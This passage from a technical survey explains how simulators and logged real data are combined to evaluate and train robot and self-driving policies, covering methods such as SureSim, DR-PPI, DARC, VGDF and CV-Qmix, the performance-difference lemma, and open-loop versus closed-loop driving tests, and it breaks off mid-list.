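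These large savings were for estimating the closest distance, which every drive has, whereas few drives have an accident. Luo and colleagues also tested the method on nuPlan, a driving dataset, where they used a simulation with traffic on fixed paths to predict the results of one with traffic that reacts, which takes more compute. The correlation between the two was only about 0.43 for how often the car came within a second of a collision at intersections. A correlation that low can remove at most 18% of the variance.

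One way to try to raise a low correlation is to train a small neural network to predict the real result from the simulated one and from features of the scenario. For a four-legged robot, the real error in following speed commands had a correlation of just 0.07 with the simulated error over 200 paired runs, and adding simulation reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3%. A network that also received the commanded speed raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6% because the 40 or 50 runs used to train the network could not also be used in the estimate.

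Luo and colleagues equate this with running 38% more real tests. That figure leaves out the runs used for training. A 6% fall in variance has about the same effect as running 6% more tests.

*X4Val* (2026) also uses learned predictors to estimate driving performance. One case study estimates a driving policy's error in Germany, where the researchers had done limited testing. The predictor receives only a camera image and the car's speed and acceleration.

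SureSim is a similar system for robot arms, based on prediction-powered inference. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used it to estimate how well pick-and-place policies would work on unfamiliar objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. Each estimate used 60 paired tests and hundreds of simulated tests on objects from a public library.

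For a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate, real and simulated scores had an average correlation of 0.72 across objects. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than a method without simulation to get an equally narrow interval. For $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot policy trained further on seven objects, the correlation was 0.59 and SureSim needed over 20% fewer real trials.

In another test of $\pi_0$, simulation did not help. The successful test used four starting positions for the object, one of which was harder than the others both in reality and in simulation. When Badithela and colleagues left that position out, the correlation between real and simulated scores fell to about −0.05. The simulated scores had reflected the difficulty of the hard position, but they did not predict the smaller differences among the other trials. The difference between real and simulated scores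 then varied more than the real scores did, and no number of extra simulations made the interval narrower than the one from real trials alone.

SureSim's interval is valid for any number of trials if the samples are independent and come from the same population. Sim2Val's calculation relies on an estimated variance, which can be too low in a small sample. Badithela and colleagues compared the two methods using one simulator as the "real" environment and a version of it with different lighting as the simulation. There, Sim2Val's intervals could contain the true average less often than their stated confidence level, and the shortfall grew with the number of extra simulations. An operator approving a policy against a safety limit should therefore prefer SureSim's type of interval, even if it is wider.

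SureSim's guarantee has a weak point in practice because the extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the 120 real ones. Badithela and colleagues removed simulated objects with no real counterpart, but if the remaining ones were easier to grasp than the real ones, the estimate would be too high and the correction would not remove the error. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses the same kind of estimate for robot manipulation, avoids this problem by drawing all its test scenes from one distribution and picking at random which to run for real.

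Operators often want to stop a test as soon as the answer is clear, especially if the policy may be dangerous. Ordinary confidence intervals do not allow for this, because checking repeatedly gives chance more opportunities to mislead. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, use simulators in a type of interval that remains valid whenever the operator stops. It works like a series of bets:

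1. For each possible value $\mu_0$ of the policy's true average score, the method starts with imaginary wealth of 1.
2. Before each real run, it uses the simulators' predictions to choose a bet $\lambda_t$ on whether the score $y_t$ will be above or below $\mu_0$.
3. After the run, it multiplies the wealth by $1 + \lambda_t\,(y_t - \mu_0)$.
4. It rules out every $\mu_0$ for which the wealth has reached 20. The values that remain form a 95% interval.

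If $\mu_0$ is the true average, the bets are fair and the wealth stays at 1 on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. This holds however the method chooses its bets, as long as it chooses each one before seeing its result. The simulator's quality affects only how quickly the method rules out wrong values. Chen and Weng give synthetic examples but no robot tests, so it isn't yet clear how many real runs the method would save.

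Developers can also use real outcomes to correct a simulator's ranking of several policies, as *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) does for policies tested in a learned simulator. Any error the simulator makes equally for two policies cancels when we compare them, but not when we compare one policy with a fixed cost limit.

### Methods that need only the baseline's logs

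An operator who has no real runs of the candidate must measure the simulator's error on the baseline's trips and reweight that error, as in the calculation for candidate A. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents two ways to do this and to put a confidence interval around the result. Both use a neural network trained on the logs as the simulator.

DR-PPI estimates the candidate's average result over all starting situations:

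1. Split the log into two halves and train a simulator on the first half.
2. Run the candidate in the simulator many times and average the results.
3. For each real trip in the second half, multiply its result by the trip's importance weight. Subtract the average result of simulated candidate runs that begin in the same situation.
4. Average these differences and add them to the simulated average from step 2.
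5. Swap the two halves, repeat, and average the two estimates. Use the variance of the terms to compute an interval.

Splitting the log matters because a simulator usually predicts new trips less accurately than those it learned from, so testing it on the same trips would understate its error.

CP-Gen estimates the candidate's result from one particular starting situation, such as a patient in a given condition. It trains a simulator on half the log, then simulates the baseline from the start of each logged trip and records the difference between the real and simulated results. It weights each difference by how much more likely the candidate is than the baseline to choose the actions in both the real and simulated trips. Because few trips start in exactly the same situation, it averages the weights over trips with similar starts. CP-Gen then uses the range containing the middle 95% of the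 weighted differences as the margin around the candidate's simulated average.

Mandyam and colleagues tested both methods on four problems. Three used a simulated environment as the "real" one: ordering stock for a shop, treating sepsis, and controlling HalfCheetah, a running robot. The fourth used MIMIC-IV, which contains patient records from a Boston hospital. They used records of patients who had received lower doses of potassium to predict the results of a policy that gives higher doses, then checked the prediction against records of patients who had received the higher doses.

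The table shows how often each method's 95% intervals contained the true value over 50 repetitions (25 for HalfCheetah). It also compares the width of one DR-PPI interval with that of ordinary importance sampling.

| Problem | CP-Gen coverage | DR-PPI coverage | True value | DR-PPI width | Importance sampling width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering stock | 98% | 96% | −429 | 1,918 | 1,930 |
| Sepsis | 92% | 96% | −0.56 | 1.19 | 1.58 |
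| HalfCheetah | 92% | 96% | 1,976 | 281.8 | 281.9 |
| MIMIC-IV | 94% | 98% | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

The coverage is close to the methods' nominal level. Adding simulated trips to the log and treating them as real did much worse. On the stock problem, this gave an interval from −808 to −754, far from the true value of −429, and its intervals missed the true value on the other three problems too.

However, DR-PPI's intervals were clearly narrower than those from importance sampling only for sepsis. Mandyam and colleagues explain that the simulator helps when the environment is random and the simulator is good, and they recommend using whichever method gives the narrower interval. (Choosing after seeing both weakens the guarantee slightly, and they leave a rigorous rule to future work.)

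Another reason, suggested by the formula, is that the simulator can remove only the noise that comes from differences between starting situations, and the noise from the weights stays. The simulated average in step 2 covers all starting situations, and the one subtracted in step 3 covers the starting situations in the log. If every trip starts in the same situation, the two cancel and only importance sampling remains. The delivery robot always starts in the same situation, so with whole-trip weights DR-PPI would still need about 40,000 logged trips to estimate A's cost with a standard error of 0.02.

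CP-Gen has a different problem with rare accidents. Its theorem covers the difference between one real run and one simulated run, and Mandyam and colleagues treat this as enough for the average. Suppose a crash happens on 1% of real trips and never in the simulator. The difference is zero on 99% of trips, so with a large log the middle 95% of differences are all zero, and the interval would put the crash rate at exactly zero. This matters less for outcomes that vary on every run, such as a patient's blood test results, but it makes CP-Gen unsuitable for judging rare, serious harm.

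Both methods also need the baseline's action probabilities. In one version of the stock problem, the baseline chose each of 11 actions with equal probability, about 0.09. When the evaluator's probabilities were wrong by 0.01 for ten of those actions, DR-PPI's coverage fell to 90%, and with errors of 0.03 it fell to 72%. The researchers also sometimes cap the largest weights, which introduces a bias that their proofs don't account for.

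### Splitting the weight in two

Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation*, use the simulator to make the weights easier to learn. The ratio that marginalised importance sampling needs can be large, and nobody has real data from the candidate to learn it from. Katdare and colleagues write it as a product:

$$\frac{d^{\,\pi}_{\text{real}}}{d^{\,\text{base}}_{\text{real}}} = \frac{d^{\,\pi}_{\text{sim}}}{d^{\,\text{base}}_{\text{real}}}\times\frac{d^{\,\pi}_{\text{real}}}{d^{\,\pi}_{\text{sim}}}.$$

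Each $d$ is how often a policy reaches a situation and takes an action there, either in reality or in the simulator. The first factor on the right may be large, but simulated runs of the candidate provide samples for one of its parts, and real logs from the baseline provide samples for the other. A neural network can learn the ratio by comparing the two datasets.

The second factor describes the sim-to-real gap for the candidate and should be close to 1 if the simulator is good. To learn it, the method reweights the logged real transitions with the first factor, so that they resemble what would happen in reality after the situations and actions the candidate reaches in simulation. It then looks for values of the second factor that make the candidate's frequencies consistent with those transitions. Finally, it multiplies the rewards from the candidate's simulated runs by the second factor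 and averages the results.

For the delivery robot, we can treat a near miss as a situation. The baseline reaches it 0.04 times per trip in reality. A reaches it 0.025 times per trip in the simulator and 0.10 times per trip in reality. The first factor is 0.025/0.04 = 0.625 and the second is 0.10/0.025 = 4. Their product is 2.5, the same weight as before. Multiplying A's simulated cost by the second factor gives 4 × 0.025 = 0.10. The second factor is far from 1 because this simulator is poor.

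Katdare and colleagues tested the method on a real Kinova robot arm. People moved the arm by remote control to create a log that covered its working space. The researchers then predicted how well an automatic controller would move the arm to ten locations. The method's mean squared error was about 60% lower than the simulator's alone. Three methods that used only the log did worse than the simulator.

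The method also did better than both alternatives on four simulated tasks in which the simulator's own prediction was typically wrong by 9 to 45%. It became less accurate as the difference between the two environments grew, and the decline was significant once the difference passed about 60%. Its results also varied a lot between runs, and it gives no confidence interval, so it is more useful for choosing which candidate to test next than for showing that one meets a safety limit.

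### Before the first deployment

DR-PPI, CP-Gen and the split-weight method can all evaluate a candidate before it has run for real, but their corrections depend on the log's coverage. In the loading-bay example, A goes fast half the time and the baseline never does. If the simulator gives a fast crossing a 5% chance of a near miss instead of the true 20%, the log can't correct that error. It can correct the simulator on the other nine steps, which contribute 0.09 near misses per trip, but the step through the bay keeps its simulated contribution of 0.025. The combined estimate is 0.115 near misses per trip, while the true value is 0.19.

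The simulator still helped, because marginalised weights alone would have given 0.09. But a confidence interval computed from the log would not account for the remaining error, since the log has no data on it.

Sim2Val and SureSim can find such an error if the operator first runs the candidate on the real robot, perhaps in a closed building or with an attendant ready to stop it. An attendant who steps in prevents harm but also changes the result, so the operator must decide whether each intervention counts as a near miss. Even in the original example, which has no dangerous loading bay, estimating A's cost with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 250 real trips, and the robot would have about 25 near misses on them. A perfect simulator would reduce the number of trips by only two or three.

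## Learning from simulated and real experience together

Developers can use simulated and real data to train a better policy as well as to evaluate one. The methods below all maximise reward without enforcing a cost limit, so someone still has to evaluate a policy trained this way.

### Values and temporal-difference errors

Most of these methods learn from transitions. A transition records one step: the situation $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$. The agent uses many transitions to learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, the total reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows its policy. Fitted value estimation learns the same kind of function for costs.

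The temporal-difference error compares the current value with what one transition suggests it should be:

$$\delta = Q(s,a) - \big(r + \gamma V(s')\big)$$

Here $V(s')$ is the average of $Q$ over the actions the policy might take in the next situation, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The part in brackets is called the target. Training adjusts $Q$ to reduce the average of $\delta^2$. Usually, one neural network, the critic, represents $Q$, and another, the actor, represents the policy. Training shifts the actor towards actions with high $Q$.

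### What goes wrong in a single pool

The simplest way to use both sources is to put all the transitions in one pool and train on random batches from it. If a share $\alpha$ of each batch is simulated, the critic minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[\delta^2] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\delta^2].$$

For a situation and action that are equally common in both sources, the best value of $Q$ is a weighted average of the simulated and real targets. Suppose a fast step by the delivery robot saves time worth 0.01, a near miss is worth −1, and a slow step is worth 0. In the real world, a fast step is worth 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, so the robot should go slowly. In the simulator, it is worth 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.005. If more than two thirds of the training data are simulated, the learned value is positive and the robot learns to go fast.

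Adding more simulated data can't fix this bias, and if simulated and real data are pooled, it makes the bias worse by raising the simulated share. Di Castro Shashua, Di Castro and Mannor (2021), in *Sim and Real*, therefore store simulated and real transitions separately and choose how often training samples from each. Training can then use scarce real data more often than its share of the dataset, but with any fixed mix, the learned values still reflect a blend of the simulator and the real environment.

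Plain mixing, which treats both sources as one, can still work well if the simulator is accurate enough. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering*, found that it did very well when some of a robot's joints could not bend as far as in the simulator, but failed when the robot's limbs were a different size. In *ODRL* (2024), a benchmark for this kind of transfer, plain mixing sometimes beat methods designed to correct for the difference between the sources.

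### Changing the reward of simulated steps

DARC, short for "Domain Adaptation with Rewards from Classifiers", trains the policy in the simulator but adds a correction to each reward. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

$$\Delta r = \log p(s' \mid s,a) - \log \tilde p(s' \mid s,a),$$

where $p$ is the real probability of the next situation and $\tilde p$ the simulated one. If the simulated robot drives through a spot where the real building has a wall, the correction is a large penalty, and the policy learns to go around.

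$p$ is unknown, but two classifiers can estimate the difference. One predicts from $s$, $a$ and $s'$ whether a transition is real or simulated. The other makes the same prediction from $s$ and $a$ alone. DARC subtracts the second classifier's log-odds from the first's so that the estimate reflects how the world responds to a state and action, rather than how often they appear in each data set.

In the delivery robot's simulator, a fast step would get a correction of −0.015 if it had no near miss and a bonus of 1.39 if it had one, since near misses are four times as common in reality as in the simulator. The average correction is −0.008, which lowers the value of a fast step from 0.005 to −0.003, so the robot correctly chooses to go slowly.

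But the correction depends on probabilities, not on how harmful an outcome is. If every reward were ten times as large, a fast step would have a value of 0.05 in the simulator and 0.042 after the same correction. The robot would then choose to go fast, although the true value would be −0.1.

DARC's guarantee assumes that every real transition is possible in the simulator, and that the best real policy would earn about as much reward in the simulator as in reality. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) calls the second assumption stringent and shows that DARC's policies do much worse in the target environment when its dynamics differ greatly from the simulator's. DARC trains a policy whose simulated runs resemble good real runs, but the same policy produces different runs under the real dynamics.

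DARC can also be too pessimistic. In a grid world that Xu and colleagues built, the agent had to leave a room to reach its goal, and some of the moves it needed led to different squares in the two worlds. DARC penalised those moves so heavily that the agent stayed in the room, even though the different squares were about equally good.

PAR, short for "Policy Adaptation by Representation Mismatch", calculates its penalty differently. Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation by Capturing Representation Mismatch*, train two encoders on real data only. The encoder $f$ turns a situation into a list of numbers, and $g$ predicts the next situation's numbers from the current ones and the action. The reward of a simulated step becomes

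$$\hat r = r - \beta\,\big[g(f(s),a) - f(s')\big]^2,$$

so the penalty is large when the simulated outcome differs from what the real data would predict. The critic then trains on both sources.

With a million simulated steps and 100,000 steps in the target environment, PAR did best on six of eight tasks, ahead of DARC and VGDF (described below). Developers have to choose $\beta$ by hand, and the best value varied between tasks.

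PAR works less well when outcomes depend on chance, because $g$ predicts only one outcome for each action. Suppose the encoders represent a near miss as 1 and its absence as 0. On a fast step, $g$ would learn to predict the real average of 0.02. With $\beta = 1$, the average penalty would be 0.005 in the robot's faulty simulator but 0.020 in a perfect one, because the perfect one produces more near misses. *DADiff* (2026), which treats PAR as a special case of its own method, reports that PAR's performance fell when the dynamics were random.

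### Discarding simulated steps

Xu and colleagues' own method, VGDF ("Value-Guided Data Filtering"), leaves rewards alone and throws most simulated transitions away:

1. Train several models on the real data to predict the next situation.
2. For each simulated transition, have every model predict where the same action would have led in reality, and use the critic to value each prediction.
3. Fit a normal distribution to those values and calculate how likely the value of the simulated next situation is under it.
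4. Keep the quarter of the batch with the highest likelihoods, and train on those transitions and the real ones.

A simulated step can therefore be kept even if it leads to the wrong state, as long as that state is about as good as the right one. This avoids DARC's problem in the grid world. It also fits the exact equation behind the simulation lemma, in which a simulator's errors matter only through their effect on future value.

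Xu and colleagues tested VGDF on eight tasks with four simulated robots. On four of the tasks, it matched or beat a policy trained for a million steps in the target environment, while using a tenth as many steps there. But on two of the eight, training in the simulator and then fine-tuning on the target data did better than VGDF.

VGDF's filter looks poorly suited to rare accidents. Most real fast steps end without a near miss, so the models would mostly predict none, and a simulated near miss would have a value that is unlikely under their predictions. VGDF would then tend to discard the simulated steps that show harm.

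### Using the simulator only to reduce noise

Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, use simulated data to make training less noisy without changing what the critic learns on average. Their method, CV-Qmix, applies a control variate to the squared temporal-difference error. The critic minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\delta_{\text{real}}^2 - \lambda\,\delta_{\text{sim}}^2\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\big[w(s,a)\,\delta_{\text{sim}}^2\big].$$

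The error $\delta_{\text{real}}$ uses the situation that actually came next, and $\delta_{\text{sim}}$ uses the average value of the situations the simulator predicts. The weight $w(s,a)$ is how often the policy reaches situation $s$ and takes action $a$ in reality, divided by how often it does so in the simulator. $\lambda$ controls how much the simulator contributes.

For each update, the method does the following:

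1. Take a batch of real transitions and compute their squared errors.
2. Reset the simulator to the situation at the start of each real transition, take the same action there, and compute the squared error for the simulated outcome. Subtract $\lambda$ times this from the real one.
3. Take a batch of ordinary simulated transitions, multiply their squared errors by $w$, and add back $\lambda$ times the average.

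The importance weight $w$ makes the simulated transitions in step 3 count as often as they would in reality. The two simulated terms then cancel on average, leaving the ordinary loss on real data. The false near-miss rate of 0.005 in the delivery robot's simulator would enter both simulated terms and cancel too.

The simulator's errors do affect the variance. Each update follows a gradient, the direction in which to change the critic, and a small real data set gives a noisy estimate of it. With $n$ real transitions and unlimited simulated ones, the variance of that estimate is

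$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\operatorname{Var}\big[b - \lambda \tilde b\,\big] + \sigma^2\Big).$$

For a given situation and action, $b$ is the average gradient under the real dynamics and $\tilde b$ is the average under the simulated ones. If the simulator is good, the two are similar, and a $\lambda$ near 1 removes most of the noise from which situations happened to be in the real data. Control variates cannot remove $\sigma^2$, the noise from randomness in how the real world responds.

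A poor simulator makes $b - \lambda\tilde b$ vary more, but, as with other control variates, the best $\lambda$ never gives a higher variance than real data alone. CV-Qmix estimates $\lambda$ during training from how closely the real and simulated squared errors vary together.

The weights cause problems where the two data sets barely overlap. A situation and action that make up 1% of the real data but 0.1% of the simulated data have a weight of 10. There are then too few simulated transitions to balance the subtracted term, so the critic can lower its loss by making the simulated error there very large. CV-Qmix therefore drops both simulated terms wherever the weight exceeds a threshold, which Hemo and colleagues set to 3. The remaining terms still cancel, and the critic learns about the excluded cases from real data alone.

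The proof assumes that the weights are known, but in practice a classifier estimates them. The method also keeps the loss from falling below zero, which helped in experiments but is not part of the proof.

The method needs a simulator it can reset to any real situation. This is easy in MuJoCo, the physics simulator used in the experiments, because a situation there consists of joint positions and speeds. For a delivery robot among people, the operator would have to recreate where everyone was and where they were heading, which the robot's sensors may not reveal.

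### Tests between two simulators

The CV-Qmix experiments used MuJoCo simulations with different physical settings for both the "real" world and the simulated one. One test measured how accurately each method learned the values of a fixed policy for Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, when the strength and direction of gravity differed between the two worlds.

Plain mixing had the lowest error when real data were scarcest. Beyond about 2,000 real samples, CV-Qmix was more accurate and kept improving. CV-Qmix also had lower error than training on real data alone at every sample size. Plain mixing with 80% simulated data helped when real data were scarce, but then levelled off at a higher error than training on real data alone. With 20% simulated data, plain mixing did about as well as training on real data alone.

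Hemo and colleagues then trained policies in one world and fine-tuned them in the other, using the four-legged robot Ant and the two-legged robot Walker2D. They compared CV-Qmix with plain mixing, PAR, VGDF and real data alone at three gap sizes.

| Gap | Result on Ant | Average $\lambda$ on Ant | Result on Walker2D | Average $\lambda$ on Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Similar to other methods | 0.37 | Similar to other methods | 0.45 |
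| Medium | Similar to other methods | 0.21 | Similar to other methods | 0.32 |
| Large | CV-Qmix clearly best | 0.08 | CV-Qmix and VGDF best | 0.25 |

The values of $\lambda$ fell as the simulator got worse, which shows that the method relied on the simulator less. PAR performed much like plain mixing. Hemo and colleagues point out that a penalty on the reward leaves the simulated next situation in the target, so the bias remains.

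The advantage on Ant appeared only when the gap was extreme. The direction of gravity differed by 5 degrees in the medium case and 30 degrees in the large one, where floor friction also differed by a factor of 2.5. In a separate test with different joint properties, both kinds of mixing beat real data alone when the gap was small. As the gap grew, plain mixing fell behind and CV-Qmix did only about as well as real data alone, so the simulator no longer helped.

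The offline tests are closer to an operator's position before deployment, because the agent learned only from fixed data. CV-Qmix did better than both plain mixing and real data alone on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and on a task where a robot arm hits a puck towards a target. The Hopper data consisted of 2,000 real transitions and 100,000 simulated ones.

However, the same policy had collected both data sets, so they overlapped heavily. An operator can arrange this by also running the baseline policy in the simulator. If the simulated data came from a very different candidate policy, the weights and the threshold could exclude much of that data.

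DARC, PAR and VGDF were also tested between simulated worlds. These tests help compare the methods under controlled changes, but they leave out many difficulties of running a real robot, such as worn parts, delayed signals and people who react to it.

### Training on physical robots

*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on a Franka robot arm, a four-legged Unitree Go1 and a small race car. The policies trained first in simulation and then on the real robots.

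Naively combining simulated and real experience can make a policy worse. The critic learned its values in the simulator, so it overestimates how well some actions will work in the real world. The actor then chooses those actions more often, which leads the robot into situations the critic has had even less training on. The researchers call this a "downward spiral".

At first, half of each training batch for the critic came from the simulator, and the researchers reduced this share to zero over five episodes. The simulated data kept the critic from changing too abruptly, and by the end the critic was learning only from real transitions, so the simulator no longer biased its targets. The researchers also updated the actor only once for every 20 critic updates, and in smaller steps. Without this change to the actor's updates, training failed to improve the policy on any of the three robots.

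After about ten minutes of training, the arm could grasp and lift a cube almost every time. But every intermediate policy ran on the real robot without being evaluated first, and people had to reset the robots and intervene for safety. This approach is acceptable for an arm lifting a cube in a laboratory, but not for a car on a public road.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, avoid trial and error on the real robot. They worked with OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, two general-purpose models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. For each of four tabletop tasks, people guided a real arm through 20 to 50 successful demonstrations, and software generated 1,000 more in simulation. The models learned to imitate both sets, then practised in the simulator with the loss

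$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}.$$

The first term rewards success in simulation. The second penalises the model for departing from the real demonstrations, so that training in simulation doesn't change its behaviour too much from what works on the real arm. The table shows average success rates on the real robot.

| Training | OpenVLA | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
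| Imitating real demonstrations only | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Imitating real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| Adding practice in simulation, anchored to real demonstrations | 64.0% | 66.1% |

On a pick-and-place task, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 81.3% of trials with the full method, but only 6.3% when the researchers removed the real demonstrations from both stages.

Simulated practice clearly improved these policies, and a few dozen real demonstrations were enough to make it useful. But Shi and colleagues tested only one trained model for each combination of method and task, with 20 trials for each drawer task and about 60 for each of the others. The real demonstrations were also all successes, so they contained no examples of the failures that a safety evaluation would have to count.

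## Replaying recorded situations with a new policy

An operator can test a candidate policy by showing it situations recorded while the baseline was running and checking what it would do next. This is the most literal form of semi-on-policy evaluation. The test is safe because no robot moves, and a computer can replay thousands of situations in parallel. Developers test self-driving cars this way and do something similar with chat logs for language models. However, each replay covers only one decision, so it doesn't show how that decision would change the situations the candidate meets next.

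### From single decisions to whole trips

An exact formula, now called the performance-difference lemma, links the quality of single decisions to the expected performance of whole runs. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) used it to work out how far a learning algorithm can change a policy in one step and still guarantee an improvement.

Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the expected cost from step $t$ onwards if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows the baseline. Let $V_t(s)$ be the expected cost if it follows the baseline from the start. The difference,

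$$\Delta_t(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s),$$

is the extra cost of departing from the baseline for a single step. (The usual name is the advantage, because for rewards a positive value is good.) Kakade and Langford's version covers endless runs with a discount factor. For a trip of $H$ steps, the lemma is

$$J_C(\pi) - J_C(\pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi,\; a_t \sim \pi}\big[\Delta_t(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

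We can see why by adding up the extra costs along one of the candidate's own trips. On average, the extra cost at step $t$ is $c_t + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - V_t(s_t)$. In the sum, every $V$ cancels except the first, which leaves the total cost of the candidate's trip minus $V_1(s_1)$, the baseline's expected cost from the same start.

The baseline delivery robot averages 0.004 near misses per step. A fast step averages 0.02, which is 0.016 above the baseline, and a slow step averages zero, which is 0.004 below it. Candidate A takes each kind of step half the time, so it adds 0.006 near misses per step, or 0.06 per 10-step trip. Adding the baseline's 0.04 per trip gives 0.10, which is A's true average.

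The lemma averages over the situations that the candidate reaches ($s_t \sim \pi$), and the log doesn't contain those. Replay uses the baseline's situations instead:

$$\hat J_C(\pi) = J_C(\pi_{\text{base}}) + \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \text{base},\; a_t \sim \pi}\big[\Delta_t(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

An operator can estimate everything in this formula from the log and the candidate's action probabilities. They estimate the extra costs by applying fitted value estimation to the baseline instead of the candidate. The log still has to cover the actions the candidate would take.

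### Why the error grows with the size of the change

In the original delivery example, the replay estimate is exact because the robot's situation never changes. It is not exact in the earlier variant, where a fast step is risky only right after another fast step, with a near-miss probability of 0.1. This time, the log records the previous speed as part of the situation.

| Share of fast steps | Replay estimate | True cost | Error |
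|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (baseline) | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| 35% | 0.090 | 0.110 | 0.020 |
| 50% (candidate A) | 0.144 | 0.225 | 0.081 |

Candidate A differs from the baseline six times as much as the 25% candidate does, and its error is 36 times as large. The replay correctly reflects that A would often go fast again after a fast step. But the previous step was fast only 20% of the time in the log, and it would be fast 50% of the time on A's own trips.

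Kakade and Langford proved a limit on this error for a policy that follows the baseline with probability $1-\alpha$ at each step and some other rule $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$. Candidate A fits this description, with $\alpha = 0.375$ and a $\pi'$ that always goes fast. In terms of cost, their result is

$$J_C(\pi) \;\le\; J_C(\pi_{\text{base}}) + \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\bar\Delta + \frac{2\alpha\gamma\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

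Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average extra cost of $\pi'$ in the baseline's situations, which replay can measure. The other term allows for the change in situations, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest magnitude of the average extra cost of $\pi'$ in any one situation. For small $\alpha$, this term grows with the square of $\alpha$, because the candidate has to depart from the baseline once to reach an unfamiliar situation and again to act differently there.

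The chance that the candidate has departed at least once in $t$ steps is $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. For A, this is 38% after one step, 76% after three and over 98% after nine. Even when $\alpha$ is 1%, the chance reaches 63% after 100 steps, or two seconds for a robot that acts 50 times a second.

Once the candidate leaves the recorded path, one error can lead to the next. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that drifts slightly from the centre of its lane and keeps drifting until it leaves the road. A replay test would put the car back in the centre before every decision, so the errors could not build up.

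Many departures are harmless, though, and the bound treats them all as if they did the most harm possible. For A, the same argument applied to a ten-step trip gives a maximum error of 0.53, more than six times the true error. Replay works best for small updates. *Safe Policy Iteration* makes the same point about using one policy's values to judge another. The estimate is good when the two policies reach similar situations, and similar policies do. Held and colleagues kept their robot's updates small for this reason.

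### Open-loop, replayed and closed-loop driving

Tests of self-driving software differ in how much the software's decisions can affect what happens next. In an open-loop test, the planner (the policy that decides where the car should go) receives a recorded scene and outputs a path for the next few seconds. The simplest score is the average distance between that path and the one the human driver took. The test takes little computation and gives the same result every time.

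Distance from the human's path is also a poor guide to how well a planner drives. A planner loses points for overtaking a parked van on a slightly different line from the human's, and its mistakes never affect the situations it faces next. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared seven planners in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* and found no significant relationship between this distance and closed-loop driving scores. UniAD, a well-known planner, stayed closest to the human path but had the second-worst driving score. They also cite earlier work in which a small network got top scores on one dataset from the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road.

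*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists several reasons for such disagreements. The first is that an open-loop test scores a policy in situations the expert reached, while a closed-loop test scores it in situations the policy itself brings about. Replay makes the same substitution in the lemma, using recorded situations in place of those the new policy would bring about.

A log-replay test simulates the car following the candidate policy's path while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. This can reveal collisions, but the other road users don't react to the simulated car. If the candidate policy brakes earlier than the human driver did, the recorded car behind may drive into it.

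*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) shows how much a simulated car's collision rate depends on how the other traffic behaves. In 3,888 scenes from Waymo's public driving data, the simulated car followed the path the original car had taken. It collided in 0.1% of scenes when the other traffic was replayed from the recording, and in 17.6% when the other drivers were simulated with simple rules.

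The car followed the same path in both tests. That path suited what the other drivers had actually done, but no longer fit when they did something else. The 17.6% therefore doesn't measure how dangerous the original driving was, and a candidate's collision rate in either kind of traffic needs the same caution.

In a full closed-loop simulation, the candidate policy observes the result of each action before choosing the next. Errors can build up, but the candidate can also correct them. When Zhou and colleagues tested a planner among reactive traffic, it reached its goal in 38% of scenes if it made one plan and followed it. It reached its goal in 51% when it kept replanning and a controller turned its plans into smooth movements, but in only 15% when it replanned without the controller.

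Closed-loop tests need a simulator that can generate whatever the car would see next. Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark, runs 220 short routes in CARLA, a simulator with artificial streets and reactive traffic. Other tests use a neural network to re-render recorded streets, as in Sim2Val. Either way, the operator again has to account for the sim-to-real gap, and a single evaluation can take hours.

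### Pseudo-simulation

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, combine real recordings with images prepared in advance. Their method is the basis of NAVSIM v2, a public benchmark. The first version of NAVSIM scored a single plan from a recorded scene against replayed traffic. The second adds a round of decisions from places where the candidate might have ended up:

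1. The planner receives a real scene and plans the next four seconds.
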